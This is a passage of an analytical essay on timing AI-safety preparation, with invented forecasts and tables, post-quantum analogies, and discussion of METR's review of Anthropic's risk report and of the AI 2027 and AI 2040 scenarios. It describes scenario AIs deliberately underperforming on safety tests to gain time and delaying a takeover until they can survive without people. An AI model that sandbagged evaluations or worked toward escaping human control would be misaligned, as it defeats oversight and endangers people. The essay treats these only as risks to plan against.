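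Under the invented forecast, an organisation that is certain to finish by the start of 2031 has a 7.5% chance of being too late. If researchers are instead equally likely to find a remedy by the start of 2031, by the start of 2036 or not until after 2036, the chance that the threat arrives by the end of 2036 with no remedy ready is (7.5 + 45.5 + 51.5) ÷ 3, or about 35%. Moving the official deadline to 2029 would not reduce this risk unless it brought in more people or money, or led researchers to work on something more useful.

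The deadline has to fall before whatever now keeps the risk low disappears. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards.

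RSA-2048 similarly protects data from quantum attack only because nobody has a large enough quantum computer, but a replacement for RSA is available. Shah and colleagues distinguish two arguments that a model is safe from misuse. The first is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The second is that it has the ability, but its safeguards have survived serious attempts to defeat them. METR's finding suggests that the case that Anthropic's models are safe still depends mostly on the first argument, so developers need the second before the models become capable enough to invalidate the first.

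Developers may not notice when the risk becomes non-negligible. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the scenario *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI deliberately underperforms to gain time. A developer that waits for a model to fail a safety test is relying on the test to detect the risk even if the model hides its ability, so it needs a margin for error as well as a date.

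### Delaying the arrival

AI developers also influence the arrival date. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI had an internal goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to HotNews.ro, though he added that the company might fail completely. Forecasting when such an AI will arrive therefore partly involves forecasting whether companies will meet their targets or abandon them.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario after *AI 2027*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a slowdown that each country can verify. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

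Delaying the threat by two years reduces the chance of being too late as much as finishing two years sooner does. On the invented forecast, being ready by the start of 2033 leaves a 21.5% chance of being too late. If every arrival date were two years later, that chance would fall to 7.5%. When nobody knows how to speed up the research, delaying the threat may be easier than finishing sooner.

An organisation that has migrated is protected whenever a CRQC arrives, so defenders don't need quantum companies to slow down, although those companies could. Someone preparing for misaligned AI depends much more on what developers do, and developers have reasons not to act alone. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments. The company had promised to slow down or stop if it could not give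 enough assurance about the risk.

Campaigners also disagree about how much delay to seek. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or "substantially 'pace'" development, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. A pace that still allows superintelligence in 2029 would give slow research little help.

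Readers of *AI 2040* questioned whether its delay would last. One argued that researchers might find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres would not prevent. A member of the project replied that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms. If the delay has a 50% chance of holding, the risk in the example falls from 21.5% to 14.5%, rather than to 7.5%.

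A successful delay would also make the original deadline look like a false alarm. If governments slowed AI development because of a forecast for 2030, and that year then passed without incident, nobody could tell from that alone whether the forecast had been wrong or the policy had worked.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day may come before AI visibly takes over, and it might come years before milestones such as the release of superhuman AI or a world economy that doubles in four years.

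In *AI 2027*, the AI takeover comes in 2030, but Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, when misaligned AI is already so capable that people are very unlikely to regain control. The AI delays its takeover because it loses little by waiting and gains time to build enough robots and factories to survive without people. Lifland admits that the team did not think much about the exact length of this delay. Anyone in the story who planned to act at the first sign of an attack would have spent more than two years preparing for a takeover they could no longer prevent.

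On the invented forecast, a planner with a 10% tolerance has to be ready by the start of 2031. If preparation stops being useful two years before the arrival date, the deadline moves to the start of 2029. Cryptography has a partly similar problem, because new encryption can't protect messages that attackers have already recorded. But the owner of a message can calculate how long it must stay secret, while nobody can calculate how far the point of no return precedes an AI takeover. That point may not be a single day, since people could lose their influence gradually.

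If AGI arrives gradually, people will find it harder to agree on a date. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, told The Guardian that the term AGI made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change. This inertia is a good reason to expect offices and factories to change slowly, but in Kokotajlo's scenario people first lose control of AI inside a few companies, where inertia is weakest.

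Colbourn ran into the same problem when he asked one of his critics how people should judge whether a system is AGI. He suggested the test of whether an AI does AI research as well as staff at the top companies, but noted that people might pass the point of no return while finding out whether such an AI existed. The more relevant a milestone is to the danger, the less useful it may be as a signal to begin preparing. A planner can use an earlier, less dangerous ability as the signal, but this leads to more false alarms.

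### Rushed research and hasty policy

Critics of early deadlines worry that people will choose whatever they can finish in time. Shah and colleagues describe this trade-off in their own work. They mainly chose approaches that are available sooner but have "rough edges" over ones that might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready. They left new risks from superintelligence for later.

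One team's choice does little harm if others keep working on slow projects. But DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams both moved away from trying to understand models fully, so the field may be losing work that would matter most if AI arrives late. The teams may have moved because of the early deadline, or because they found complete understanding too difficult, in which case dropping it was sensible on any forecast.

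Suppose a quick project has a 20% chance of producing a remedy by the start of 2029, and a slow project has a 60% chance by the start of 2035. The table shows, under the invented forecast, the chance that the threat arrives while no remedy exists. The last column assumes that half of the "later or never" cases are "later", and that the two projects succeed or fail independently.

| Projects | Unprotected arrival by the end of 2036 | Unprotected arrival at any time |
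|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 41.5% | 60.9% |
| Slow only | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| Both | 35.3% | 43.0% |

The quick project is slightly better if only arrivals up to 2036 are counted, even though it is only a third as likely to succeed. The slower project is better once later arrivals are included. A planner who required all research to finish by the 10% date would give up the large benefit of running both. The critics are therefore right to object to one early deadline for everything, but by the same numbers, a planner would also lose a lot by waiting for the better method alone.

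A bad law or treaty can do harm even if the threat never arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that these drawbacks are smaller than the risk of a race. But if safe superintelligence takes 20 years to develop, countries would bear them for that long.

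Fear of an early date can also make harsher measures attractive. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted governments to punish researchers for sharing advances in AI, as they do for sharing some military secrets. A member of AI Futures Project replied that such punishment would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims, but that the group might accept it if that harm could be limited.

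Governments can start early on hiring auditors and setting standards for internal controls, because neither step commits anyone to a particular theory of alignment and both can be revised later. But a company could meet a 31 December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and METR's review shows that even experienced outsiders may be unable to rule out a serious risk. Governments therefore also need to set a deadline for evidence that would justify training or releasing a more capable model.
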